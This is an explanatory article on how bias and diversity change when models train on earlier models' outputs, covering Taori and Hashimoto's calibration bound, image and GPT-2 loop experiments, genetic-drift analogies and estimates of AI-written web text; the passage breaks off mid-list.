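# Bias and value amplification when models are trained on their own outputs

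## How model outputs return to training data, and what counts as amplification

To build a machine-learning model, developers gather a large collection of texts or images and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs resemble the collection. For most of the field's history, people made nearly all of the training examples. Now people also publish what models write, developers gather this material for training, and some developers have models write training examples directly. A *self-consuming loop* is repeated training in which a model's outputs enter the training data of later models. One turn of the loop (train, produce data, train again) is a *generation*.

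Training models on the outputs of earlier models can amplify a bias, leave it unchanged, or reduce it. For example, if a model associates nursing with women slightly more strongly than its training data did, a successor trained on its outputs may inherit that stronger association and strengthen it further. The outcome depends on how the training loop works, and the loops that researchers study differ considerably from one another and from ordinary commercial training.

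### One turn of the loop

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) introduces the problem with the example of a photo tagger. A developer collects photos that people have posted and tagged by hand, and trains a model to predict the tags. Some users then post new photos with the model's tags, while others keep tagging by hand. Later the developer collects photos again, with both kinds mixed together, and trains the next tagger on them. If the first tagger tended to label female doctors as nurses, the new training data includes those mistakes, and nothing marks them as mistakes. Taori and Hashimoto also recount that Google researchers had already begun to watermark the output of their translation system because they feared that it would train on its own translations.

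In the formal version, each generation adds *m* photos with human tags and *k* photos with model tags to the existing dataset. The *human-data share*, α, is the fraction of the new photos that people tagged, m/(m + k). With 200 human-tagged and 800 model-tagged photos, α is 0.2. The photos always come from the same source, and only the labels change. Taori and Hashimoto defend this assumption by arguing that a tagger hardly influences what people photograph. The assumption fits a tagger better than a chatbot, because a chatbot may determine the subject of whole pages that its users publish.

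The developer can keep earlier data and add to it (*accumulation*), as in the tagger case, or train each generation only on the newest batch (*replacement*). Each generation can start from the same initial model (a *fresh start*) or from the previous generation's weights (*continued training*), which lets a tendency survive in the weights after it has disappeared from the data. Outputs may enter the data raw or after *curation*, for instance when users post the labels they like and delete the rest. The loop may also involve one model or several. Web text comes from many companies' models, so a new model picks up tendencies from competitors' models as well as from its own predecessors. An experiment with replacement, no human data and a single model is cheap to run and easy to analyse, but it is very far from commercial practice.

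### Sampling, imitation and preference

For a given input, a model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible output. These probabilities sum to one and form a *probability distribution*. A language model produces a distribution for the next token (a word or piece of a word), picks a token, and repeats. It can pick by *sampling*, so that a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten, or it can always pick the most likely token.

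Whether a model always picks the likeliest label or samples from its predicted probabilities strongly affects how the loop changes the data. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A tagger that always picks the likeliest label tags every ambiguous photo "nurse". Suppose the dataset holds 300 such photos, 200 of them tagged as nurses, and the tagger labels another 300. The share tagged as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A tagger that samples would label about 200 of the new photos as nurses, leaving the share at about 67%. However, it would be right only about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first tagger, so a developer who cares only about accuracy will choose the one that skews the dataset. Taori and Hashimoto use this contrast to derive a bound on how far a loop can shift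 the data.

Language models go through several kinds of training. *Pre-training* teaches the model to predict the next token over a vast body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to imitate a smaller set of example texts, such as questions with good answers. In *preference training*, people or a judge model compare outputs, and training makes the preferred outputs more probable. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF usually fits a separate model to predict the judgements, then trains the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. DPO trains the language model on the compared pairs without that separate model.

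Imitation training teaches a model to match the proportions in its examples, while preference training pushes it toward the outputs that judges prefer most often. If judges favour one of two phrasings in 60% of comparisons, a model that imitates the preferred responses will use that phrasing about 60% of the time, but a model trained without restraint to produce preferred responses will use it nearly always. Developers do restrain preference training, usually with a penalty for straying far from the initial model, but it still pushes the model toward the majority choice from the start.

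### The routes back

Web text is the oldest route by which model outputs return to training data, and it predates chatbots. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a widely used training set drawn from web pages, and found significant amounts of machine-generated text, including output from translation software. The paper predicted that the proportion would rise, and it has.

Developers also produce training text on purpose. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text that the data company DatologyAI generated for the Trinity family of language models. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web text, about 1 trillion were multilingual, and about 800 billion were computer code. The largest Trinity model was trained on 17 trillion tokens. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page in another form. For example, one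 configuration in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.2 to turn web text into more than 10 million tutorials. The subject matter of rephrased text comes largely from the human page and the wording from the model, so a bias in which topics appear could come from people while a bias in tone comes from the model.

Model-written labels are harder to notice, because they can shape a training set without adding any model-written text to it. Developers filter web text with a classifier, a small model trained to score pages for quality. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the classifier for Llama 3 learned from scores produced by the earlier Llama-2-70b. The classifier for DCLM, an open project on training data, learned from model-written instruction data as examples of good text and raw web pages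 as examples of bad text. In both cases, one model's output helps determine which human writing the next model is trained on. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a family of small language models, describes a small self-consuming loop in a working data pipeline, in which the pages that a classifier marked as good or bad after its first round of training became the training data for its next version.

The last route is user feedback. People rate a chatbot's answers, choose between two drafts, or ask for a new one, and the company can turn these reactions into preference data. The model writes all the text, but users' preferences determine which outputs count as examples to follow.

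### How much of the web is model-written

Three measurements from 2026 give headline figures of 35%, 10% and 24%. The figures look contradictory mainly because they describe different sets of pages.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled only newly published English-language websites. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the longest paragraph of each site. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

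The web also holds decades of older pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English pages of any age from a July 2026 crawl. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third, close to the result of Dolezal and colleagues. However, that second figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew puts at about 10% to 15% of all pages, and those pages are not a random subset.

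The widest survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive that developers use to build many training sets. It corrected for detector errors by treating flags on pages crawled before 2022 as false alarms. It estimates that about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text were AI-generated or AI-edited in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

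The share varies widely across the web. Visokay and colleagues put it at 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% on .com addresses, 14.6% on .org, and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It is 11.6% among the domains that other important domains link to most, such as Wikimedia and the large publishing platforms, and 27.5% in the least connected tier, which includes dog-walking services and roofing contractors. The two least connected tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since the end of 2021.

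The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprisingly large, since both studies used Common Crawl data from a month apart and the open version of Pangram. The correction for missed text explains part of it. The detector caught roughly 72% of fully AI-written English in benchmark texts, which would raise 10% only to about 14%. The detector settings probably explain more. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, when almost none came from a chatbot, while the detector used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages crawled before 2022. This suggests that Pew used a stricter setting, which would miss more AI text. The narrow interval around 24% also understates the uncertainty. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs a prior assumption to distinguish a change in the detector's hit rate after 2021 from a real change in AI text. The model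 also estimated that their second detector, Binoculars, performed at about chance level on web pages, so their estimate depends heavily on Pangram, as do the other two studies. All three studies found a rise in AI text, but its exact size is much less certain.

The model-written share of web pages is not the model-written share of training data, because pages differ in length and developers discard most of what they crawl. The rules behind C4, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) largely adopted, drop pages that are too short or that contain a curly bracket. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that an education-oriented filter kept 1.3 trillion of the resulting 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, or under 9%. That filter may let through more model-written pages than their share of the web would suggest if it favours polished explanatory prose, or fewer if it favours university sites. The first possibility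 is hard to dismiss because the filter was trained on annotations by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Web surveys also do not include synthetic text that developers commission directly.

Dolezal and colleagues expect the change in the web to affect pre-training but not the later stages, because those mostly use newly generated data. But a model often generates that data, so the later stages may still have a feedback loop of their own. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination in crawled text, concludes that any large crawl must be presumed contaminated "to an unknown degree". Outside observers therefore cannot determine α for a commercial model, although researchers set it themselves in experiments.

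### From one training step to many generations

Tracking a bias requires a *bias statistic*, which gives each output a value and averages the values over many outputs. For example, a caption might score 1 if it calls the nurse a woman and 0 if it calls the nurse a man. The value can also measure a text's toxicity, political lean or positive sentiment. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written and AI-assisted sites averaged 0.70 for positive sentiment and other sites 0.34, so a crawl that includes more of the former starts from a more positive baseline.

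The standard demonstration that training can enlarge a bias involves no loop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, worked with imSitu, a collection of photos in which annotators had named the activity and the person performing it. For an activity *o* and a gender *g* they defined the bias score as

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c counts the images that combine the activity with the gender and the sum runs over both genders. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training images of cooking. After training, the model named a woman as the cook in 84% of its predictions on new images from the same source. This is *amplification in one training step*: the statistic is higher in the outputs than in the data.

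The average amplification was smaller than for cooking. Across 212 activities, the lean toward the already favoured gender grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities that began with a lean of at least 70%. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. On a second task, recognising objects in photos, the average was 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues then forced the predictions to stay close to the gender ratios of the training data. This removed 40% to 48% of the average amplification with almost no loss of accuracy, so at least that much of the amplification wasn't needed for accurate predictions.

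Zhao and colleagues never trained a second model on the first one's predictions, so the increase they measured can't be multiplied by the number of generations. A second model might raise the 84% figure, reproduce it, or lower it if enough human-labelled photos are added in between. *Amplification across generations* means that the statistic keeps growing each time a model is trained on the previous one's outputs, and only an experiment that repeats this training can show it.

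Whether a model shows amplification depends on what it is compared with, so a study should state its baseline each time. Suppose women appear in 67% of cooking images in the original data and 84% of those the first model produces, and the figure stays at 84% for four further generations. The last model shows amplification of 17 percentage points relative to the original data but none relative to the first model, because the trait has held its strength, which is called *maintenance*. If the later generations instead fell from 84% to 75%, the trait would show *decay* relative to the first model while remaining above its level in the original data.

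*Drift* is the broader word for any change in a statistic across generations, in either direction, and some of it is pure chance. If a model's true share is 67%, the share in a random sample of 1,000 outputs will typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the next generation trains on that sampled share. These errors are not biased in either direction, so they tend to cancel in an average over many runs, but they need not cancel within one run. In a loop with replacement, no human data and a tagger that samples perfectly, every run eventually ends with all nurses or all doctors. Two-thirds of the runs end with all nurses and one-third with all doctors, while the average over runs stays at 67% throughout. Taori and Hashimoto's measure of amplification would be zero for this loop, because it averages over the random draws of data and training before comparing the result with the human data.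 A researcher who does only one run, however, can mistake chance for a tendency.

*Model collapse* is a different kind of failure, in which repeated training on generated data causes a loss of quality and of rare patterns. *SynthSentry* describes its hallmark as the loss of the tails of the original distribution, so that a model forgets valid but uncommon events.

### Falling toxicity and fluent bias

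If a language model writes toxic text in 4% of cases, and the people whose text it trained on do so in 10%, toxicity has fallen. Taori and Hashimoto measure amplification as the absolute gap between the human data and the model's outputs, so this model scores 6 points, the same as if its toxicity had risen to 16%. That suits their purpose, which is to find out whether a loop stays near its starting point, but it is misleading as a measure of whether a bias has grown. Zhao and colleagues' score keeps the sign and would count a weakened bias as a negative number. If the next generations of the model produce toxic text in 5%, 6% and 7% of cases, toxicity is growing relative to the first model but is still below the human data. A developer who compared the latest model only with the original data would see nothing wrong until the figure passed 10%.

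A bias can also grow while the text stays good. For example, a loop that generates news articles might produce 55% that lean to one political side in the first generation and 80% in the tenth, with grammar, vocabulary and range of topics unchanged. This is amplification without model collapse, and fluency tests would not detect it. Collapse can also occur without amplification, as when a model loses rare words and dialects but still describes women and men as doctors in the same proportions as before. Both occur together when the rare pattern being lost is the minority case. A tagger that stops labeling women as doctors, for instance, has lost part of the tail and strengthened a stereotype. Fluency tests are a poor way to detect even collapse, since research that *SynthSentry* cites found that output stayed grammatical and confident long after factual accuracy had begun to fall.

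## Copying errors and the calibration bound

A tagger that always picks the most likely label will label all the ambiguous photos of female health workers as nurses, while one that samples keeps the data's ratio of two nurses to one doctor. Taori and Hashimoto derived a general limit on total distortion from this contrast. It holds for any number of generations, as long as people keep supplying some of the labels and each round of training distorts its data by no more than a fixed amount.

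### Consistent calibration

The distortion in one round of training is the *calibration error*, δ: the gap between the bias of a model's outputs and the bias of its training data. For the nurse photos it is 33 percentage points if the tagger picks the likeliest label and zero if it samples perfectly. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* with error δ if

|E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, f(x))]| ≤ δ

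for every possible labelling of the same kind of input. Here x is an input, y its label in the data, f(x) the trained model's label, and φ the bias statistic, for instance 1 for "nurse" and 0 for "doctor". The average E runs over random draws of the data and over the randomness in training. The 2023 version of the paper has the same definition under the name "uniform faithfulness".

The condition has to hold for every labelling because the loop changes the labels as it runs. A method that copies a 67% dataset exactly but turns an 80% dataset into 95% has a δ of at least 15 points, even if the loop starts at 67% and the first model shows no error.

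Sampling is a direct way to get a small δ. If the model's probability for every event is within δ of that event's proportion in the training data, then the bias of its sampled labels is also within δ of the bias in the data, for any statistic that runs from 0 to 1. Predicting the most likely label has no such guarantee, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

### From one error to a ceiling

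The proof follows the dataset from one generation to the next. Let d(t) be the gap between the bias of the dataset at generation t and the bias of the original human data, so that d(0) = 0. The dataset holds n(t) examples and has three parts:

- the n(t−1) old examples, with gap d(t−1);
- m new examples with human labels, with gap zero;
- k new examples with model labels, with a gap of at most d(t−1) + δ, because the previous model learned from a dataset that was already off by d(t−1) and added its own error.

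The weighted average of the three simplifies to

d(t) ≤ d(t−1) + [kδ − m·d(t−1)] / n(t).

Model labels push the gap up by an amount proportional to kδ, while human labels pull it back in proportion to the gap itself. The two forces balance at d = kδ/m. A dataset that starts at zero can approach this value but never pass it, since each step covers at most the fraction m/n(t) of the remaining distance. The model trained on the dataset then adds at most one more δ, so amplification relative to the human data never exceeds

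δ + kδ/m = δ(m + k)/m = δ/α.

A loop with replacement makes the arithmetic easier to see. The recursion that follows is an illustration and not part of the theorem. Each generation trains on a mixture of human data (share α) and the previous model's outputs (share 1 − α), and its model adds δ in the same direction every time:

b(t+1) = δ + (1 − α)·b(t).

The gap b stops growing when b = δ + (1 − α)b, which again gives b = δ/α. With 80% model labels, α is 0.2. If δ is 0.02, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.036, 0.049 and 0.059, and tends to 0.10. If δ is 0.20, the limit is 1.0, which guarantees nothing because a share can't move by more than 1 anyway. With no human data, the formula adds δ to the gap every generation, without limit.

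Accumulation has the same upper limit, kδ/m, but approaches it far more slowly. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula for a finite number of generations, the dataset's remaining distance to this limit shrinks roughly as the dataset's growth factor to the power −α. With α at 0.2, the dataset must grow 32-fold to cover half of that distance, so a short experiment can look stable while it is still far below the limit. Keeping the old human data is not enough to hold the bound fixed if no new human data is added. Setting m to zero in the same derivation gives a bound of about δ(1 + ln(n(t)/n(0))), which is 3.3δ after tenfold growth and keeps rising slowly.

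### Errors that grow with the bias

The recursion above adds the same δ whatever the current state of the data. A model might instead exaggerate whatever lean it finds. Let L be the lean of the outputs, measured in percentage points away from an even split, h the lean of the human data, and g the factor by which training and output together multiply a lean. As a second illustration,

L(t+1) = g·[αh + (1 − α)·L(t)].

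To first order, the lean keeps growing if (1 − α)g exceeds 1. Suppose people's labels lean 10 points toward women and α is 0.2. With g = 1.1, the product is 0.88 and the lean settles at about 18 points. With g = 1.3, the product is 1.04 and the lean grows until the share labelled as women is so close to 100% that the approximation fails. More human data lowers the ceiling when the error is additive, but when it is multiplicative, more human data can determine whether the lean settles at a moderate level or grows to an extreme.

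Sampling temperature, an ordinary setting of language models, produces multiplicative errors. Most chatbots sample at some *temperature* T, which means the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches zero the model always picks the likeliest token. Near an even split, a temperature of 0.7 multiplies a lean by about 1/0.7, or 1.43. A model that has learned the nurse proportions perfectly and samples its labels at that temperature outputs 73% nurses instead of 67%. In a loop with replacement and 20% human data, the next three generations output 79%, 84% and 89%, and the share settles near 96%. With half human data it settles near 82%. The stabilising effect of sampling therefore depends on using the model's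 unaltered probabilities, and every adjustment that favours likely outputs weakens it.

Errors can also depend on the current bias in other ways. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed text from Google's small model Gemma-2-2b-it over three generations and describes a gender bias that moved toward the same level regardless of where it started. This would require an error that changes sign as the bias increases.

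### Two experiments with images

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in 2022 on three tasks, accumulating data and training a new model from scratch at each generation. The mildest used CIFAR-5m, a collection of small synthetic images in ten classes, which they rebalanced so that half of the images showed dogs. They measured bias as the share of predictions that were "dog". They began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 per generation for 90 generations. The dog share rose by 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new images and by 0.3 points when they labelled 50%. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

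This stability needs an explanation, because an image classifier outputs its most likely label instead of sampling. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) proposed one in *Distributional Generalization*. They changed the labels of 30% of the dogs in a training set to "cat" and trained a network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The network then labelled roughly 30% of new dogs as cats and treated the other classes normally. The effect resembles a rule that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. That rule never samples, but it reproduces the 30% because about 30% of new dogs most closely resemble a mislabelled one. A network that memorises its examples can therefore keep the nurse ratio where an ideal classifier that always outputs the most likely label would not. Nakkiran and Bansal offer this as a conjecture with experimental support, and it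 applies only to groups that the network can tell apart.

Taori and Hashimoto also ran a harsher version of the dog experiment. The theorem uses the initial δ throughout, but in practice δ shrinks as data accumulate, which makes the bound loose. To keep δ from shrinking, they trained each generation on a random subset of 50,000 images. Amplification was larger and came much closer to the bound but stayed below it. In a variant with a smaller surplus of dogs, measured amplification exceeded the bound in one setting. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to variation between runs, since the theorem limits only the average over many runs and they had three.

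Gender labels were much less stable. The second task used imSitu, the photo collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification in one training step. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people in the data, 70% on average. The first model already labelled 90% of the people in these activities as women. After 16 generations, the share was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50% model labels. In mostly male activities, where women made up 31% of the people in the data, the share labelled as women fell below 10%. Because the loop pushed both groups of activities toward their stereotypes, an average over all activities could have hidden much of the change.

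| Task | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, 80% model labels | 70% women | 90% | 97% |
| imSitu, 50% model labels | 70% women | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-2, sampling | 0.1 quotation marks | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-2, beam search | 0.1 quotation marks | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The imSitu result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Amplification reached 27 points relative to the human data, but 20 of those points were present before any model output entered the training set. The loop contributed 7 points in one setting and 5 in the other. The result also does not strongly confirm the bound. With δ at 0.20, the long-run ceiling on amplification is 1.0 for 80% model labels and 0.4 for 50%, but the share of people labelled as women could rise by only 0.3 before it reached 100%. Any outcome, including no further change, would have fallen within these limits. Taori and Hashimoto sensibly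 read the high bound as a warning of instability, but it was not a forecast of how far the bias would grow.

### Quotation marks in GPT-2's text

The third task used text instead of labels. Taori and Hashimoto took about 100,000 sentences of varying toxicity, split each into a prompt and a continuation, and trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to write the continuations. Each generation added 1,000 human and 4,000 model continuations to a dataset that began with 20,000. They generated text with either *nucleus sampling* or *beam search* and compared the two. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Beam search approximates picking the most likely output by keeping the ten most probable partial texts at every step, extending each, and returning the most probable result at the end.

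Toxicity changed little after the first model. People's continuations were toxic in 23% of cases and the first model's in 14.5%. After 13 generations, the rate was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling and had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. The other statistic was the average number of quotation marks per continuation, a rough measure of repetition because repetitive outputs in this task tended to contain many of them. It rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

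Beam search thus exceeded the bound that Taori and Hashimoto had computed from its first model, though the comparison depends on which form of the bound one uses. The first model's error was about 2.4 quotation marks, so δ/α allows an eventual gap of 12, more than the observed 5.6. But the finite-time formula, applied to a dataset that had grown from 20,000 to 85,000 examples, allows a count of only about 4.8 by generation 13, and the measured count was 5.7. Random variation between three runs might explain a small excess, but probably not one this large. One of the theorem's premises must therefore have failed, most likely the one about δ, which would mean that beam search distorted the later datasets more than the first. For nucleus sampling, the same calculation allows a count of about 0.7, and the measured count was 0.6.

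Feedback alone explains even less in a run where the model supplied only 5% of the new continuations. The bound limited amplification to 1.05 times the initial error, yet Taori and Hashimoto report that beam search still strongly amplified quotation marks. Part of that amplification is the initial error itself, which their definition includes. If the count of quotation marks also kept rising, the model-written text can't have caused the rise just by shifting the average, since it made up less than 4% of the final dataset. The calibration error of beam search would have had to increase as the dataset grew.

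*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, found that beam search produced degenerate text even from the larger GPT-2 Large. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) later compared six decoding methods in training loops with no human data. Beam search and always picking the most likely token led to the most severe collapse. Sampling from unaltered probabilities gave the best overall results for one model, SmolLM2, but did not help every model, and sampling at a temperature of 0.9 led to the most repetitive text. The 2025 study measured quality and diversity rather than a social bias, and because α was zero, the bound does not constrain its results. Like the GPT-2 experiment, the study found that picking likely outputs speeds up degradation.

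Conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The rise from 2.5 to 5.7 is therefore weak evidence about text from current chatbots. It is more relevant to models that attach labels, such as taggers and quality filters, because these commonly output the most likely answer or keep whatever scores above a threshold.

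### Overfitting as a remedy

If memorisation makes image classifiers behave like samplers, it might do the same for a language model with beam search. Taori and Hashimoto tested this by training GPT-2 for five times as many passes over the data, so that it would *overfit*, or learn the particulars of its training examples at the expense of general patterns. After 13 generations, the overfitted model wrote 0.8 quotation marks per continuation, compared with 5.7 for the ordinary model. The count had grown over the loop by a factor of 1.4 for the overfitted model and 2.3 for the ordinary one.

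The remedy made the model much worse at predicting unseen text. Its *perplexity*, a measure of this that corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, rose from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-token sequences in the overfitted model's output also appeared in its training data, up from 11% before the remedy, and a score for how well continuations matched their prompts fell from 0.35 to 0.26.

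In the 2023 version, Taori and Hashimoto compared the remedy with simply dropping the model's least confident continuations before they enter the dataset. Dropping 20% or 50% of continuations controlled the quotation marks about as well, but toxicity ended 12 points away from the human level, compared with 6 for the overfitted model. The overfitting experiment is a valuable test of the theory, which correctly predicted that a seemingly harmful change to training would stabilise the loop. But overfitting is hard to recommend in practice, because switching the ordinary model from beam search to nucleus sampling brought the count down to 0.6, with only 2% copied sequences and no damage to the model's perplexity.

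### Where the premises can fail

The ceiling depends on a steady supply of human data from an unchanged source, but people's habits change. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of the iPhone, which changed the pictures people take and upload, and they note that a changing human baseline would require a new definition of amplification and a new derivation. They also assume that the model's share of new data is constant, and mention ChatGPT as a reason to doubt it. If α falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over some years, the ceiling rises from 1.25δ to 5δ even if the model copies as accurately as before. Even plentiful human data can fail to stabilize the training loop if people have begun to imitate the models.

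The mix of inputs must also stay the same, which is a safer assumption for taggers than for chatbots. Without this assumption, the proof can't carry δ from one generation to the next, because a change in the mix of photos can raise δ even if people and models label each photo as before.

The bound also assumes that calibration error does not grow with the dataset. Taori and Hashimoto consider this reasonable for well-tuned training. In two variants of the dog experiment with 50% model labels, the bias fell over time, probably because δ shrank faster than feedback could build up. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), however, trained image classifiers on different fractions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and found a less simple relation. As the training set shrank, one-step amplification first rose, as the assumption requires, but then fell when the set became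 very small. A loop that starts with very little data could therefore go through a period in which each new model distorts its data more than the last. The quotation marks suggest a similar problem for beam search.

The weakest premise in practice is the estimate of δ. The theorem requires the largest error over all possible labellings, but Taori and Hashimoto measured the first model's error on the original human data, which they acknowledge is only a lower bound on δ. The temperature example shows how this can make the calculated cap too low. At T = 0.7, the first model raises the share of nurses from 67% to 73%, an error of 6.2 points. With half human data, the bound then appears to cap the share at 79%, but the loop settles near 82% because the error grows to almost 8 points as the data become more skewed. The theorem holds when δ is set to the larger error. A developer could get a better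 estimate by relabelling the original data at several levels of skew, training a model on each version, and taking the largest error as δ.

The theorem describes averages over many runs, so a single loop can exceed the ceiling through random loss in finite samples. It also assumes that every model output goes back into the data. In practice, people post some outputs and discard others, and this selection can shift the data even when the model copies perfectly.

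Later work supports the general idea more than it tests the formula. For example, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that imitation training on a model's own text did not typically amplify traits, as expected if δ is small. It did not estimate a ceiling from a first model and check whether later generations stayed within it. The bound is therefore most useful for comparing designs before running them. Doubling the human-data share lowers the ceiling by the same factor as halving δ, and for a tagger, halving δ may need only a change in how the model picks its outputs.

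## Random loss of minority patterns and the share of human data

Even a model with zero calibration error changes its data, because it passes on only a finite sample of what it has learned. The δ/α ceiling limits an average over many runs, but a developer has only one run, in which chance alone can permanently remove a minority pattern.

### A perfect copier and a 10% minority

Suppose a model is trained on 100 short biographies of engineers, 10 of them about women. It learns the proportion exactly and writes 100 new biographies, each with a 10% chance of being about a woman. The developer trains the next model on those alone. The new batch contains 10 women on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. If it contains 7, the next model learns a share of 7%, and the share has no tendency to return to 10% in later generations. After ten generations, the standard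 deviation of the share across runs has grown to about 9 percentage points.

Once a batch contains only men or only women, every later model can write only about that group. As in the loop of nurse and doctor labels, the odds match the starting shares, so women disappear in 90% of runs and men in the other 10%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show more generally that a perfect copier in a closed loop ends up producing a single output, and that the chance of any given output being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

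Biologists call this process genetic drift. Their standard description of it is the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the model's formulas to chains of AI models. It measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen examples differ, which is 18% for the engineers (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). With *n* examples per generation, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. With 100 examples, it halves in about 69 generations.

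The half-life grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With a million independent examples it is nearly 700,000 generations, far more than any company will train. A 10% minority in a large dataset is therefore unlikely to disappear by chance. The risk is greater in small fine-tuning sets. It may also be greater in synthetic datasets where thousands of texts come from a few prompts, because such texts resemble each other and count as fewer independent examples.

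### Why the rarest patterns go first

Chance matters most for patterns that occur only a few times. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the probability that a word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* words as (1 − p)^M. By the same formula, if women make up 10% of the biographies, a batch of 100 will include none about once in 38,000 tries, but a 1% minority will be missing 37% of the time. A pattern that occurs once in a million examples has the same 37% chance of being absent from a batch of a million.

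Riis also shows that a phrase can disappear while all its words remain. He studied n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. When a three-word sequence drops out of the data, the model falls back on shorter sequences, and its text stays fluent but becomes more generic. Riis does not claim that modern language models follow the mathematics of n-grams, but if something similar happens in them, a dialect could lose its idioms long before its vocabulary, and a count of dialect words would miss the loss.

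Trained networks can lose diversity more slowly or faster than pure drift would cause. In Gilestro's experiments, two kinds of sequence generator lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator trained on handwritten digits lost diversity faster because it concentrated on the most common shapes. It started with thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and, after fifteen generations of training on its own output, drew only one kind.

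### Twenty human examples per generation

Now suppose that people write 20 of the 100 biographies in each generation and the model writes 80. If the current share of women is x, the expected share in the next batch is 0.8x + 0.02, so each generation removes a fifth of any deviation from 10% while sampling adds a new one. The two effects balance when the variance V satisfies

V = 0.64V + 0.0009 − 0.008V.

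This gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Shares of 5% or 15% are common, but the minority can't disappear permanently, because new human examples bring it back. These figures again assume a perfect copier.

Gilestro gives a general formula for the diversity at which such a loop settles. With *m* human and *n* model examples per generation, the fraction of the human data's diversity that survives is

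m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²).

For the biographies, this is 97%. When human examples are a small part of the batch, the formula reduces to roughly 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on *n*. One human example per generation preserves two-thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%, regardless of how many model outputs are in the batch. Gilestro concludes that the number of human examples matters, not their share.

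That conclusion holds for random loss but not for a model that errs consistently in one direction. If 20 human biographies join 10,000 model-written ones, the standard deviation is still about 5 points, so the loop is as well protected from random loss as before. But α is now 0.2%, so the ceiling of δ/α is 500 times the calibration error, which is too high to offer any protection. A developer therefore has to track the share of human data to limit systematic bias and the number of human examples to keep rare patterns.

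A dataset can keep most of its overall diversity and still lose a particular rare pattern. A pattern of frequency *p* appears at least once in a batch of *m* human examples with probability of about 1 − e^(−mp), so a batch of 1/p examples has only a 63% chance of including it in each generation. Gilestro reports that documented pipelines for aligning frontier models use over 98% synthetic data. At 98%, a dataset of a million examples would include 20,000 human ones. That is plenty to include a pattern found in 10% of human texts, but too few to reliably include one found in 1 in 20,000.

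Choosing the human examples deliberately helps. In one of Gilestro's simulations, with 1,000 items in ten topics, taking all the human examples from one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when the examples were spread evenly across topics.

### Three sources of error

Real models are not perfect copiers, and Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error that can build up over generations:

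- *Statistical approximation error* comes from finite samples and vanishes as the sample grows. It is the only error in the biography example.
- *Functional expressivity error* comes from a model that can't represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe data with two separate peaks.
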